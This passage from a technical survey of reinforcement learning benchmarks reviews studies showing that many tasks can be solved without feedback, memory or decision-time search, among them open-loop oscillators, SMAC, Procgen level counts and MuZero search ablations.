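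Raffin and colleagues compared the oscillators with several learning algorithms. Two of them, SAC and the older DDPG, train neural networks to map observations to actions. Each method had a budget of one million steps, and the oscillators also had a second run with three times the budget:

| Task | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple budget | SAC | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 2,130 | 4,514 | 265 |
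| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 4,003 | 10,538 | 11,267 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,056 | 4,039 | 1,240 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 357 | 240 | 25 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 2,500 | 3,192 | 563 |

The oscillators had the best score on Swimmer, so a fixed rhythm is enough there. On the other four tasks, with the same budget, they earned between 23% and 47% of SAC's return. Even those percentages somewhat overstate how well the robots moved, because the standard rewards for Ant, Hopper and Walker include one point for every step the robot has not fallen over. An episode can last 1,000 steps, so a robot that merely stayed up would collect about 1,000 points, and the oscillators' first scores on Ant and Hopper are not far above that. The scores above 2,000 with the triple budget are better evidence that a robot can travel without sensor feedback.

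The robot still uses some feedback about its state. A low-level controller reads the actual position and speed of each joint to turn the policy's target positions into torques. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment because real robots usually come with one. They suggest that extra oscillators might replace it, since the torques look periodic too, but they did not try this. The experiment shows that a robot can move forward without feedback on its overall height, tilt or speed.

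The oscillators' scores fell when Raffin and colleagues pushed the robot in random directions about 50 times per episode. An open-loop policy can't correct for a push or get up after a fall. But the oscillators transferred well from simulation to a real four-legged robot, though they slowed from 0.55 to 0.36 metres per second. SAC was faster in simulation, at 0.81, but managed only 0.04 on the real robot. Raffin and colleagues had deliberately trained SAC without the random variation that engineers often add to prepare a policy for real hardware.

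One can't tell what a task requires from what a successful agent uses, because the agent may depend on inputs that the task doesn't require. In a further experiment, Raffin and colleagues added noise to a single sensor, and SAC's performance fell quickly. When they trained SAC with the noise present, it learned to ignore that sensor and still scored well.

Results are similar on the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) let a trained agent control each robot for 15 actions, then handed control to a program whose only input was the actions so far. One program was a neural network trained to predict the agent's next action, and another used LZ4, a file compression algorithm, to favour actions that continued a repeating pattern. Although LZ4 had no training on robots, it made the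 cheetah and the walker run almost as well as the trained network did. On a task with a swimming fish, the trained network did worse than random actions until it had 25 actions as input. Open-loop control works best when good movement is periodic, so its success with running robots does not show how well it would do on tasks such as reaching for an object.

Raffin and colleagues used version 4 of their five tasks. Gymnasium, the software library that distributes them, has since released version 5.

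### StarCraft units that see only the time

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of 14 battles in the video game StarCraft II. In each battle, a team of agents has to beat an army run by the game's built-in AI. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near that unit. Many papers have used SMAC to test how well agents cooperate with such limited views.

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested whether the agents needed to observe the battle. They used two leading algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, to train policies whose only inputs were the current timestep and the unit's number. Each unit therefore followed the same sequence of actions, or of action probabilities, in every battle. Both algorithms could still use the full state of the battle during training, as they normally do.

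Across all the maps, these open-loop policies did significantly worse than policies with normal observations, but the difference varied widely. With MAPPO, Ellis and colleagues found no clear difference between the two on four maps (bane_vs_bane, 2s3z, 3s5z and 1c3s5z). On two maps with larger armies of marines, 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, observations helped considerably, though the open-loop policy still won often. On 2c_vs_64zg, where two large walkers face 64 small attackers, MAPPO's open-loop policy learned nothing.

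QMIX learned a good open-loop policy for the last map, so MAPPO's failure there was due to training. MAPPO's results alone would have made the map look like one that requires observations. That left only four maps where neither algorithm learned a good open-loop policy: corridor, 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Another algorithm might learn one for some of these.

Ellis and colleagues also tested how much the observations affect QMIX's estimates of future reward. They trained a second network to reproduce the estimates from the timestep alone. On all maps but one, the typical error was below 12% of the average estimate. This is weaker evidence than the win rates, because choosing between two actions may depend on a difference much smaller than 12%, even if the timestep predicts the remaining reward quite well in a battle that usually goes the same way.

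On the maps that open-loop policies win, SMAC doesn't test memory or whether units can make up for what their teammates can't see, because those policies ignore their observations. They can win because the original maps fix the unit types and starting positions, and little else in a battle is random.

To address this, Ellis and colleagues created SMACv2, which draws the units and starting positions at random in each episode. They report that open-loop policies no longer learn to play it successfully. In an optional mode, only the first unit to spot an enemy is sure to see it, so one unit regularly has information that another needs. Results from the original SMAC and SMACv2 therefore measure different abilities, even though the game and the units look the same.

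### Text without meaning

An agent may need observations to do well on a benchmark without needing to understand them. Text adventure games describe each scene in words and take typed commands. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (2021), Yao and colleagues replaced the text with hashes, which are codes computed from the text that have no relation to its meaning. The agents still learned to play, even though the games appear to test language understanding.

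A hash preserves only whether two texts are identical. The same description gets the same code every time, but "You are in a dark cave" and "You are in a gloomy cavern" get entirely different codes despite their similar meaning. An agent that sees only hashes can recognise a scene it has met before and recall which command worked there. That can be enough in a game that is the same in every episode. In a new game, every code would be unfamiliar and the hashes would not help, whereas an agent that understood the words could at least guess that a lamp is useful in a cave.

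### Networks with random weights

The policies so far all came from some form of training or search. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) instead tested untrained reactive policies. They generated small neural networks by drawing every weight at random, and tested each one for 20 episodes.

They did this for five classic control tasks, with 10,000 networks of each of three sizes. In CartPole, the best known of the five, the agent must keep a pole balanced on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. It sees the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. The smallest network has no hidden layer and multiplies these four numbers by eight weights to decide which way to push. More than 3% of these networks solved the task, meaning they averaged at least 195 out of 200 points.

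At that rate, random weight guessing takes about 33 guesses on average to find a solution and has a 95% chance of finding one within 100. Oller and colleagues reasonably call CartPole trivial. Solving it doesn't distinguish a sophisticated learning algorithm from a lucky guess, let alone test planning or memory.

The other tasks were harder to guess:

| Task | Best average score | Score that counts as solved |
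|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 200 | 195 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 96.1 | 90 |
| MountainCar | −120.2 | −110 |
| Acrobot | −72.8 | −60 |
| Pendulum | −635.3 | −140 |

In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A few of the largest networks, fewer than one in a thousand, solved the continuous version, where the agent chooses how hard to push. No network reached the threshold on the last three tasks.

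Those three tasks need only a reactive policy. The agent observes the positions and speeds that determine what happens next, so memory would not help. Random guessing fails on Pendulum because good weights are rare, and training is meant to find them. Oller and colleagues present their method as a way to measure how rare good policies are, which is separate from what abilities a good policy needs.

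### Acting on the values of random play

Some benchmarks are too hard for guesswork but need much less foresight than they appear to. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) asked how well an agent would do if, at each step, it took the action with the highest average return assuming all later actions are random. This is called acting greedily on the random policy's values.

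Take a game of two moves, each either left or right, with these final scores:

| First move | Then left | Then right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 |
| Right | 6 | 2 |

A random player averages 5 points after opening with left and 4 after opening with right, so the greedy agent opens with left. No random moves follow its second move, so it can compare the actual scores. It picks left again and gets 10, the best possible score. If the 2 is changed to a 6, a random player averages 6 after opening with right, so the greedy agent goes right and gets 6 points instead of 10. It undervalues left because the random player's average includes a bad second move that the greedy agent would never make.

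One more step of lookahead solves the second game. The purely greedy agent compares the average score after each opening move, which doesn't account for how a competent player would continue. If it compares the best score instead, it goes left, because the best score there is 10, against 6 for the other move. The resulting policy is reactive in either case.

To find out how often this is good enough, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic tasks from popular benchmarks. It includes 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen, a set of procedurally generated games, and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid. For each task they listed every state that an agent can reach, in some cases tens of millions, so that they could calculate the random policy's values and the optimal return exactly. They also trained PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm,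 for five million steps on each task:

| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy action on random values is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Greedy action on random values is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

Choosing the action with the highest expected return, assuming random play afterwards, was optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks, including 80 of the 95 that PPO solved. Most of the remaining tasks required looking only a few steps ahead before assuming random play. PPO's success is therefore poor evidence that it can reason far ahead, since most of the tasks it solved don't require it.

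The 24 tasks in the top right corner need another explanation. A policy can be optimal in principle and still be hard to learn. Suppose only one sequence of 50 moves earns any reward. Choosing the action with the highest expected reward under random play is still optimal, because the correct move leaves a tiny chance of reward and the others leave none. But an agent that explores at random will almost never see the reward, so it can't tell which action has the higher value.

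Laidlaw and colleagues capture both difficulties in a single number, the effective horizon. They define it through a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), which builds up a list of actions one at a time. To choose the next action, GORP:

- replays the actions it has already fixed
- tries every possible sequence of the next k actions
- finishes the episode at random, m times for each sequence
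- fixes the first action of the sequence with the best average return

With A actions to choose from, the effective horizon is

H = k + log_A m

for the k and m that find an optimal policy most cheaply. If there are two actions, and one step of lookahead with eight random games per action is enough, H is 1 + 3 = 4. In a task of T steps, GORP needs T²A^H steps of experience, whereas the worst case for any algorithm grows with A^T. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, H is at most 10.2. The worst-case formula gives about 10^25 steps of experience for a task of that size, and both PPO and DQN solved it in under 1.5 million.

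A task can have a long delay before the reward without requiring planning. Suppose each correct move earns a point, but the game awards all the points at the end. Each correct move still raises the average final score under random play by a point, so the effective horizon is as short as if the game awarded each point immediately.

Across BRIDGE, the effective horizon was a better predictor of how much experience PPO needed than any of the four earlier measures that Laidlaw and colleagues tested. Its rank correlation with the experience needed was 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the next best measure. The count of 104 tasks is therefore probably relevant to how PPO learns, not just to random play.

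### Short episodes and added randomness

The BRIDGE tasks are much shorter than the games they come from. Episodes last 10 to 200 steps, partly because Laidlaw and colleagues had to keep the number of states manageable. Machado and colleagues let an Atari game run for up to five minutes, or 3,600 decisions. If a task stops after 50 steps, mistakes whose effects appear later don't lower the score, so random play may be a better guide to the opening of a game than to the whole game.

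Laidlaw and colleagues could not compute exact values for full-length games, so they ran GORP on deterministic versions of seven Atari games. It beat both PPO and DQN on two games and one of them on three more. This suggests that the finding isn't confined to short episodes, but seven games are a small sample. GORP's output is also a memorised list of actions, like the Brute's.

BRIDGE also treats each Procgen level as a separate, fixed task, whereas researchers normally use Procgen to test agents on held-out levels. An optimal policy for one level may be useless on the next, so the count of 104 doesn't show how well simple policies would do on held-out levels.

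The most obvious objection is that all 155 tasks are deterministic. In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made BRIDGE stochastic by adding sticky actions to every task. In more than half of the revised tasks, acting greedily on the random policy's values still earned at least 95% of the optimal return. The first paper counted only exactly optimal policies, so the two proportions are not directly comparable.

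The follow-up also introduced SQIRL, a version of GORP for random environments. GORP can return to exactly the same state again and again to average over random games, which is rarely possible once chance plays a part. SQIRL instead trains a neural network on random play to estimate the values of states, including ones it has not met before, and then applies up to five steps of lookahead. The number of revised tasks that each algorithm solved, out of 155, was:

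| Algorithm | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| PPO | 96 |
| DQN | 76 |
| SQIRL | 69 |
| GORP | 26 |

SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed. The comparison favours SQIRL somewhat, because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned its lookahead and amount of random play separately for each task. Even so, SQIRL solved nearly as many tasks as DQN while looking at most five steps beyond random play.

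GORP learns an open-loop sequence, a fixed list of actions. Sticky actions are supposed to defeat such sequences, and in most tasks they did, but in 26 tasks, about one in six, GORP still reached the optimal average return over 100 test episodes. Some of these may be lucky averages, since Laidlaw and colleagues tested each algorithm repeatedly during training and counted a task as solved if any test reached the optimal return. In the rest, the agent doesn't need to look at the screen even when its controls are unreliable.

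## What happens when the number of training environments is varied

An agent can get a high score on a fixed level by memorising it. If agents succeed this way, training on more levels should make memorising harder and improve their play on unseen levels. Several groups have tested this by varying the number of training levels while keeping the game, the learning algorithm and the amount of practice the same. They measure the generalisation gap, which is the difference in return between the training levels and unseen levels.

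### How many levels it takes to close the gap

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) ran the experiment on CoinRun, a platform game they wrote for it. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the episode, and the coin is the only reward. A program generates the levels, so their number is practically unlimited.

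They used PPO to train agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one further agent on a new level in every episode. Each agent had 256 million steps of practice and no further training before the test. They repeated this with two networks, a small one from early work on Atari games and a deeper one called IMPALA. These are the percentages of levels solved:

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
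|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks were almost perfect on those levels but failed a third of the new ones. Their success on the other two thirds overstates what they had learned. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) trained a policy on a slightly revised CoinRun with its observations blanked out, and it still earned about half the maximum reward.

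The number of levels needed to close the gap depends on the network as well as the game. With 4,000 levels, the gap was less than two points for the deeper network and nearly twelve for the small one. The training method matters too. With only 500 levels, Cobbe and colleagues improved play on unseen levels by using standard remedies for overfitting. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more.

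In RandomMazes, another of their games, the agent sees only the nine-by-nine cells around it and uses a recurrent network, an LSTM, for memory. With 1,000 training mazes, it solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. With 16,000, the gap was still almost 12 points, and it closed only at about 128,000. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that having to remember past experience makes generalising harder, and they wonder whether LSTMs suit the task. But RandomMazes differs from CoinRun in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

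*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also found that deep reinforcement learning "generalizes well" in simulated tasks once the training data are diverse enough. Overfitting was more prominent when the observations came from natural images.

### What a memorising agent learns

An agent that does well only on its training levels may be a reactive policy that recognises each level and recalls what to do there, rather than one that repeats a fixed list of moves. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found agents doing this in small mazes, where they had to collect objects with positive rewards and avoid objects with negative ones, for a maximum total reward of 2.1.

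On the simplest mazes, agents with convolutional networks scored 2.1 in training whether they had 10 mazes or 10,000. But their average score on new mazes rose with the number of training mazes, from −0.1 with 10 to 1.2 with 100, 2.0 with 1,000 and 2.1 with 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues then flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half in each training maze, and kept the same flips whenever that maze came back. An object's appearance no longer indicated whether its reward was positive or negative, so an agent could do well only by learning what each object was worth in each maze. Agents trained on 1,000 such mazes scored 2.0. With 10,000 mazes the average fell to 1.2, or 1.6 for a larger network, so the networks were running out of capacity but had still memorised a great deal. On new mazes with ordinary rewards, these agents scored slightly below zero.

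Sticky actions ruined the Brute's memorised button presses in Atari games, but they did not reveal memorisation in these agents. Zhang and colleagues trained agents without sticky actions, then tested them with sticky actions on the same mazes. Even agents that did badly on new mazes still scored well, and starting them from random positions didn't reveal the problem either. A repeated action only moves the agent to a nearby cell, where it still recognises the maze and can carry on. Adding randomness within a level is therefore enough to detect an open-loop policy, but detecting a reactive policy that has memorised its levels requires testing it on new ones.

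### Variety can make training easier

Cobbe and colleagues extended the CoinRun experiment to Procgen's 16 games, training agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost all the games, agents overfitted strongly to small training sets and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

More surprisingly, in many games the return on the training levels also rose once the training set was large enough. An agent that only memorised levels should do worse as the set grows. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help the agent with others.

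They also trained PPO on the smallest possible set, a single difficult level in each of eight games. PPO scored zero in all eight after 200 million steps. A fixed list of moves would solve any solvable level among them, but random play almost never reaches the reward, so PPO had no reward to learn from.

Training on a fixed sequence of levels can give a misleading impression of progress. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. Each success led to the next level and any failure ended the episode, roughly as in many Atari games. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but almost nothing they had learned carried over to levels drawn at random from the whole distribution.

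A small generalisation gap can result from poor performance in training. In some Procgen games, agents trained on 500 levels had a small gap only because they did badly on those levels too.

### How doubt about a new level can make memory useful

A finite training set usually leaves some doubt about how to play a new level. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) argues that because of this doubt, an agent may need memory to do its best on new levels even if it can see the full state. This is consistent with the theorem that every finite MDP has an optimal reactive policy, because the theorem concerns the best policy for the actual environment, while the paper considers the best policy given only what the training levels reveal.

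Suppose an agent stands at the junction of a maze, with a sign always in view. It has trained on two levels. In one, the sign is a red circle and the reward is to the north. In the other, the sign is a blue square and the reward is to the south. In the test level, the sign is a red square. A rule based on colour and a rule based on shape both fit the training levels perfectly, but the colour rule puts the test reward to the north and the shape rule puts it to the south.

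Say the colour rule has a probability of 0.6. Each wrong turn costs one point and puts the agent back at the junction, and the episode ends when the agent finds the reward or has made ten wrong turns. Three policies then have these expected costs:

| Policy when the sign is a red square | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Always turn north | 4.0 |
| At each attempt, turn north with probability 0.55 and south otherwise | 0.98 |
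| Turn north, then south if that was wrong | 0.4 |

All three can play the two training levels perfectly, so we can't tell them apart by their training scores. The best policy needs memory because the agent sees the same position and sign after a wrong turn as before it. Someone who knew the rule would need no memory and incur no penalty.

Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as an epistemic POMDP, in which the hidden part of the state is which environment the agent is in, out of all those consistent with its training. If the agent's prior beliefs are right, its expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time. The best policy therefore generally uses memory, and the best policy without memory may have to randomise. For repeated guessing, they show that a policy without memory should choose each answer with probability proportional to the square root of its chance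 of being right, which gives the 0.55 in the table.

One test of the idea used a task in which an agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses the label until it is correct, losing a point for each wrong guess. DQN learned to give one label per picture, so when its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it kept repeating that guess. An agent that guessed at random after its first mistake did better on new pictures, and so did one that tried the labels in order of confidence. All three agents performed equally well in training.

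The best choice under uncertainty may even be one that is not the best in any single level. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows, which works 95% of the time, or follow a map, which always works if the robot reads it correctly. In any one zoo, the map is the better choice for a robot that can read it. But a robot that misreads one new map in ten should look through the windows.

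The practical method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises disagreement between them. The combined policy keeps any action that at least one of the four favours. The experiments used 200 training levels from each of four Procgen games, chosen because earlier agents had large generalisation gaps on them. LEEP beat PPO on unseen levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's return on unseen levels fell during training until it was lower than the untrained policy's, while LEEP avoided this decline.

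LEEP's combined policy is reactive, so these results support hedging between actions but don't show that memory helps. The case for memory also depends on the agent being able to try again after a wrong turn. If that turn ended the episode, as in Bakker's T-maze, the best policy in the red-square level would be to turn north.

### When adapting is worth the time

Even with second chances, an agent may not have enough time to benefit from what it learns during an episode. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) work out when adapting pays, using a two-armed bandit, a game in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One lever always pays 0. The other pays a varying amount, with an average μ that stays the same within an episode but changes between episodes. The best strategy depends on three numbers:

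- σ_p, the uncertainty about the task: μ follows a normal distribution across episodes, with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p
- σ_l, the difficulty of learning: individual payouts vary around μ with standard deviation σ_l
- T, the agent's lifetime: the number of pulls in an episode

The agent tries the uncertain lever n times and estimates μ from the payouts and the known distribution. If the estimate μ̂ is positive, it pulls that lever for the rest of the episode, and otherwise it pulls the safe one. Its expected return is

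R(n) = −n + (T − n) · E[ μ · P(μ̂ > 0 | μ) ]

The first term is the average loss from exploring, since the uncertain lever loses one point per pull on average. The second is what the agent earns afterwards by pulling that lever whenever it looks worthwhile. An agent that always pulls the safe lever earns 0, so learning is better only if R(n) is above 0 for some n. The boundary between learning and a hard-coded choice is where the maximum of R(n) equals 0.

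With σ_p and σ_l both equal to 1, the uncertain lever is better in 16% of episodes. By this formula, an agent with 100 pulls should use two of them to explore, for an expected return of about 2.3, while an agent with 40 pulls should never pull the uncertain lever. If σ_l rises to 10, exploring doesn't increase the expected return until the agent has about 4,100 pulls. If σ_p falls to 0.3 instead, the uncertain lever is better in only one episode in about 2,300, so the agent has almost nothing to gain by learning.

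Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent networks on this game for many combinations of σ_p and σ_l. The networks' behaviour matched the theory, including the sharp boundary and its shift with lifetime. Near the boundary, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their starting conditions. Some learned to explore, but others never tried the uncertain lever and so didn't use their memory to learn, even though learning was the better strategy in this range.

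Episode length had a similar effect in a small grid world with three hidden rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of 5 places, and the largest could be in any of 11. After reaching a reward, the agent returned to its starting point and could go back for more. Agents trained with short episodes walked straight to the small reward. With longer episodes they learned to search for the medium reward, and with the longest they searched for the largest. The distribution of levels was the same throughout, so a designer who shortens episodes to save computing time can turn a test of exploration and memory into one that a fixed route solves.

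### The landscapes in which planning helps

The layout of an environment also affects how much planning helps. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated a prey animal crossing a 15-by-15 grid to safety while a faster predator hunted it. Before each move, a planning prey simulated up to 5,000 future states with an accurate model of the predator. A prey acting from habit chose one of the planner's earlier successful runs and repeated its moves to the end, favouring runs that had worked before.

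Mugan and MacIver tried 200 landscapes, from open ground to dense clutter. Habit did about as well as planning in open and dense landscapes, where the successful routes were much the same from one episode to the next. In open ground, for example, the prey did well to keep to the edges. Planning had a clear advantage at intermediate levels of clutter, which by their measure corresponds to obstacles on about 8% to 15% of the cells. These landscapes had clusters of cover next to open areas, so the prey could hide or lure the predator away, and the right move depended on what the predator did.

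The planning prey also needed to see the predator. When Mugan and MacIver limited its view to five cells or fewer in landscapes with many possible escape routes, it did no better than a habitual prey with unlimited visual range. A hybrid prey that planned only when entering or crossing well-connected areas survived about as often as one that planned at every step.

This comparison overstates the case for planning because the habitual prey followed an open-loop policy. It could use the predator's starting position to choose a run, but ignored everything the predator did afterwards. The planner could both watch the predator and predict its moves, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of watching from that of predicting. Mugan and MacIver did not test a reactive policy, which would watch without predicting. Such a policy could be a small table with an action for each combination of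 prey and predator positions, since a grid of 225 cells has only about 50,000 of them. The table would not account for a predator that had just gone behind an obstacle, but it might still recover much of the planner's advantage.

### One reactive rule for every level

Training on varied levels stops an agent from relying on memorised ones, but a single reactive rule may still work on all of them. On CoinRun, the deeper network solved 98.3% of unseen levels after training on an unlimited number of levels, without memory or an explicit search procedure. It saw one frame at a time, with two small squares in the corner showing the character's velocity. CoinRun levels differ in appearance and obstacle placement, but an agent can solve them all by running right and avoiding whatever is in the way. Hubinger and colleagues' argument that variety favours learned search therefore hardly applies here.

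The same is true of much of Procgen. Cobbe and colleagues report that policies without memory do about as well as recurrent ones on the default games, though several games have variants that need memory. They designed the games so that a good score depends mainly on recognising important objects and making the right movements.

An agent can solve some levels without seeing them. In Procgen's Maze, where a mouse has to find a piece of cheese, the policy with blanked-out observations earned about 4 points out of 10 on the hard setting. The cheese is the only reward, so this policy must have found it in about 40% of mazes, presumably the smaller ones, where wandering is often enough. In BigFish, where the player has to eat smaller fish and avoid larger ones, the same kind of policy earned almost nothing. Both games generate a new level for every episode, so the number of levels can't explain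 the difference.

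## What is lost when search is removed from agents that plan

Researchers can also take an agent that plans, switch off its search, and measure how much its score drops. If the drop is small, an agent can do well on the task without decision-time search.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, an agent that learned to play these games without being given their rules to plan with. MuZero is well suited to testing the effects of removing search because it uses search to choose actions, gather experience and train its policy, and researchers can switch off each use separately.

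### How MuZero plans and learns

MuZero has three learned parts:

- The representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action (the policy network) and an estimate of the return from there (the value network).

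Training only pushes the hidden state to predict rewards, values and policies, so it doesn't have to match the screen or the board and can leave out anything that doesn't affect those predictions.

To choose an action, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures from the current situation. Each simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree, taking the action with the highest value of

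Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average return the search has found after that action, and P is the policy network's probability for that action. N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the action in this state, N(s) is the total over all actions in the state, and c is about 1.25. When a simulation reaches an untried action, the dynamics function predicts the result and the value network estimates the return from there. The search then updates the averages along the path.

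Suppose the policy network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B a probability of 0.2. After 16 simulations, the search has tried A 15 times with an average return of 0.4, and B once with a return of 0.9. The formula gives 0.65 for A and 1.4 for B, so the next simulation tries B.

MuZero's search runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. MuZero then picks an action at random, favouring those the search tried most often. Each action's share of the tries also becomes the training target for the policy network. If the search tried A 20 times and B 30 times, the target is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. Over time, the policy network learns to output these probabilities directly, so later searches start from better guesses.

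Without search, a trained MuZero can still choose actions with its policy network. This is close to a reactive policy, though the network's input includes some recent history. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the policy network alone did well on Atari. Search raised the average score slightly, with gains up to about 100 simulations per move. In Go, the agent kept improving as search time increased to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training.

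### Removing search one use at a time

Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on eight tasks. Two were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, and another was Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman with generated mazes. Three were simulated control tasks: swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a cheetah run and making a humanoid stand. The other two were Go on a nine-by-nine board and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, which one wrong push can make unsolvable.

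They compared five versions of the agent. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of full MuZero:

| Version | Policy targets from | Actions in training from | Actions at test from | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | One step of lookahead | Policy network | Policy network | 46.7 |
| Learning only | Deep search | Policy network | Policy network | 68.5 |
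| Data only | One step of lookahead | Deep search | Policy network | 66.7 |
| Learning and data | Deep search | Deep search | Policy network | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Deep search | Deep search | Deep search | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Using it for both learning and data raised the median from 46.7 to 90.3, and using it at test time as well added less than 10 points. But the medians hide large differences between tasks:

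| Task | Learning and data | Learning only | Data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 100.3 | 91.9 | 109.4 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 67.6 | 104.9 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | 46.0 | 57.7 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| 9x9 Go | 55.5 | 48.8 | 34.5 |
| Acrobot | 32.6 | −0.1 | 27.7 |

Search at test time greatly improved the agents' performance only in Acrobot and Go. Without it, the Acrobot agent lost two thirds of its score, and the Go agent's win rate against Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level, fell from 72% to 40%. On the other six tasks, the policy network alone achieved at least 87% of the score reached with search.

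The 88.1 for Sokoban understates the loss from removing search. The full agent solved 97% of the puzzles and the policy network alone solved 85%, so the share of unsolved puzzles rose from 3% to 15%. Most puzzles in this set don't require search at decision time, but it clearly helped with some.

### How deep the search has to be

Hamrick and colleagues also limited how many steps ahead the agent could search during training, without changing the number of simulations. They then tested the policy network alone. In most tasks the limit made little difference, and a two-step tree gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees improved performance in Sokoban, Go, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman but reduced it in Minipacman.

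A two-step search can account for distant consequences because the value network estimates what happens after the second step. The result therefore shows that the agent can learn good moves without simulating long sequences, but the games may still have long-term consequences. Laidlaw and colleagues' finding that a few steps of lookahead are often enough has a similar explanation, but they used the returns of random play instead of a trained value network.

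The number of simulations during training had a stronger effect than search depth. More simulations improved the policy network in every task up to a point, but too many made it worse in several tasks. In Ms. Pacman, two simulations per move were enough for the agent to learn well.

### Search in unfamiliar mazes

If planning helps an agent cope with new situations, search should be more useful on levels the agent hasn't seen. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, then running them on new mazes from the same generator and on a hand-made maze modelled on the one in Ms. Pacman.

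With the learned model, search improved scores on new mazes only very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, and scores dropped sharply after that. Replacing the learned model with the game's own simulator, which predicts what happens next without error, helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But the score levelled off far below that of an agent trained directly on the test mazes, and it began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

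Even with a perfect model, the search depends on the policy network to propose moves and the value network to evaluate the results. If these networks work poorly in the new mazes, the search has little to guide it, and if they work well, the agent may not need search.

### What this says about the benchmarks

Hamrick and colleagues infer that many popular reinforcement learning environments may not fully test sophisticated reasoning, including some that seem to need it, like Sokoban. The evidence that tasks don't fully test decision-time search is fairly strong for the six where the policy network kept most of the score without it.

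The evidence doesn't show that these tasks can be learned without planning. The policy network scored 90.3 only because search had produced its training targets and data, and the version with one step of lookahead scored about half as much, so planning seems necessary during training, at least for this method. The policy network might also carry out something like a search within its layers, as other researchers have found in networks trained on Sokoban.

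All the experiments used a single algorithm. Each agent learned only one task, and most tasks were deterministic and fully observable. Hamrick and colleagues call for similar studies with several tasks per agent, more randomness and more hidden information.

### When the model is the weak point

Search may also add little because MuZero's model is poor, even if a better planner could do much more. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studies this on three fully observable, deterministic tasks: the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout.

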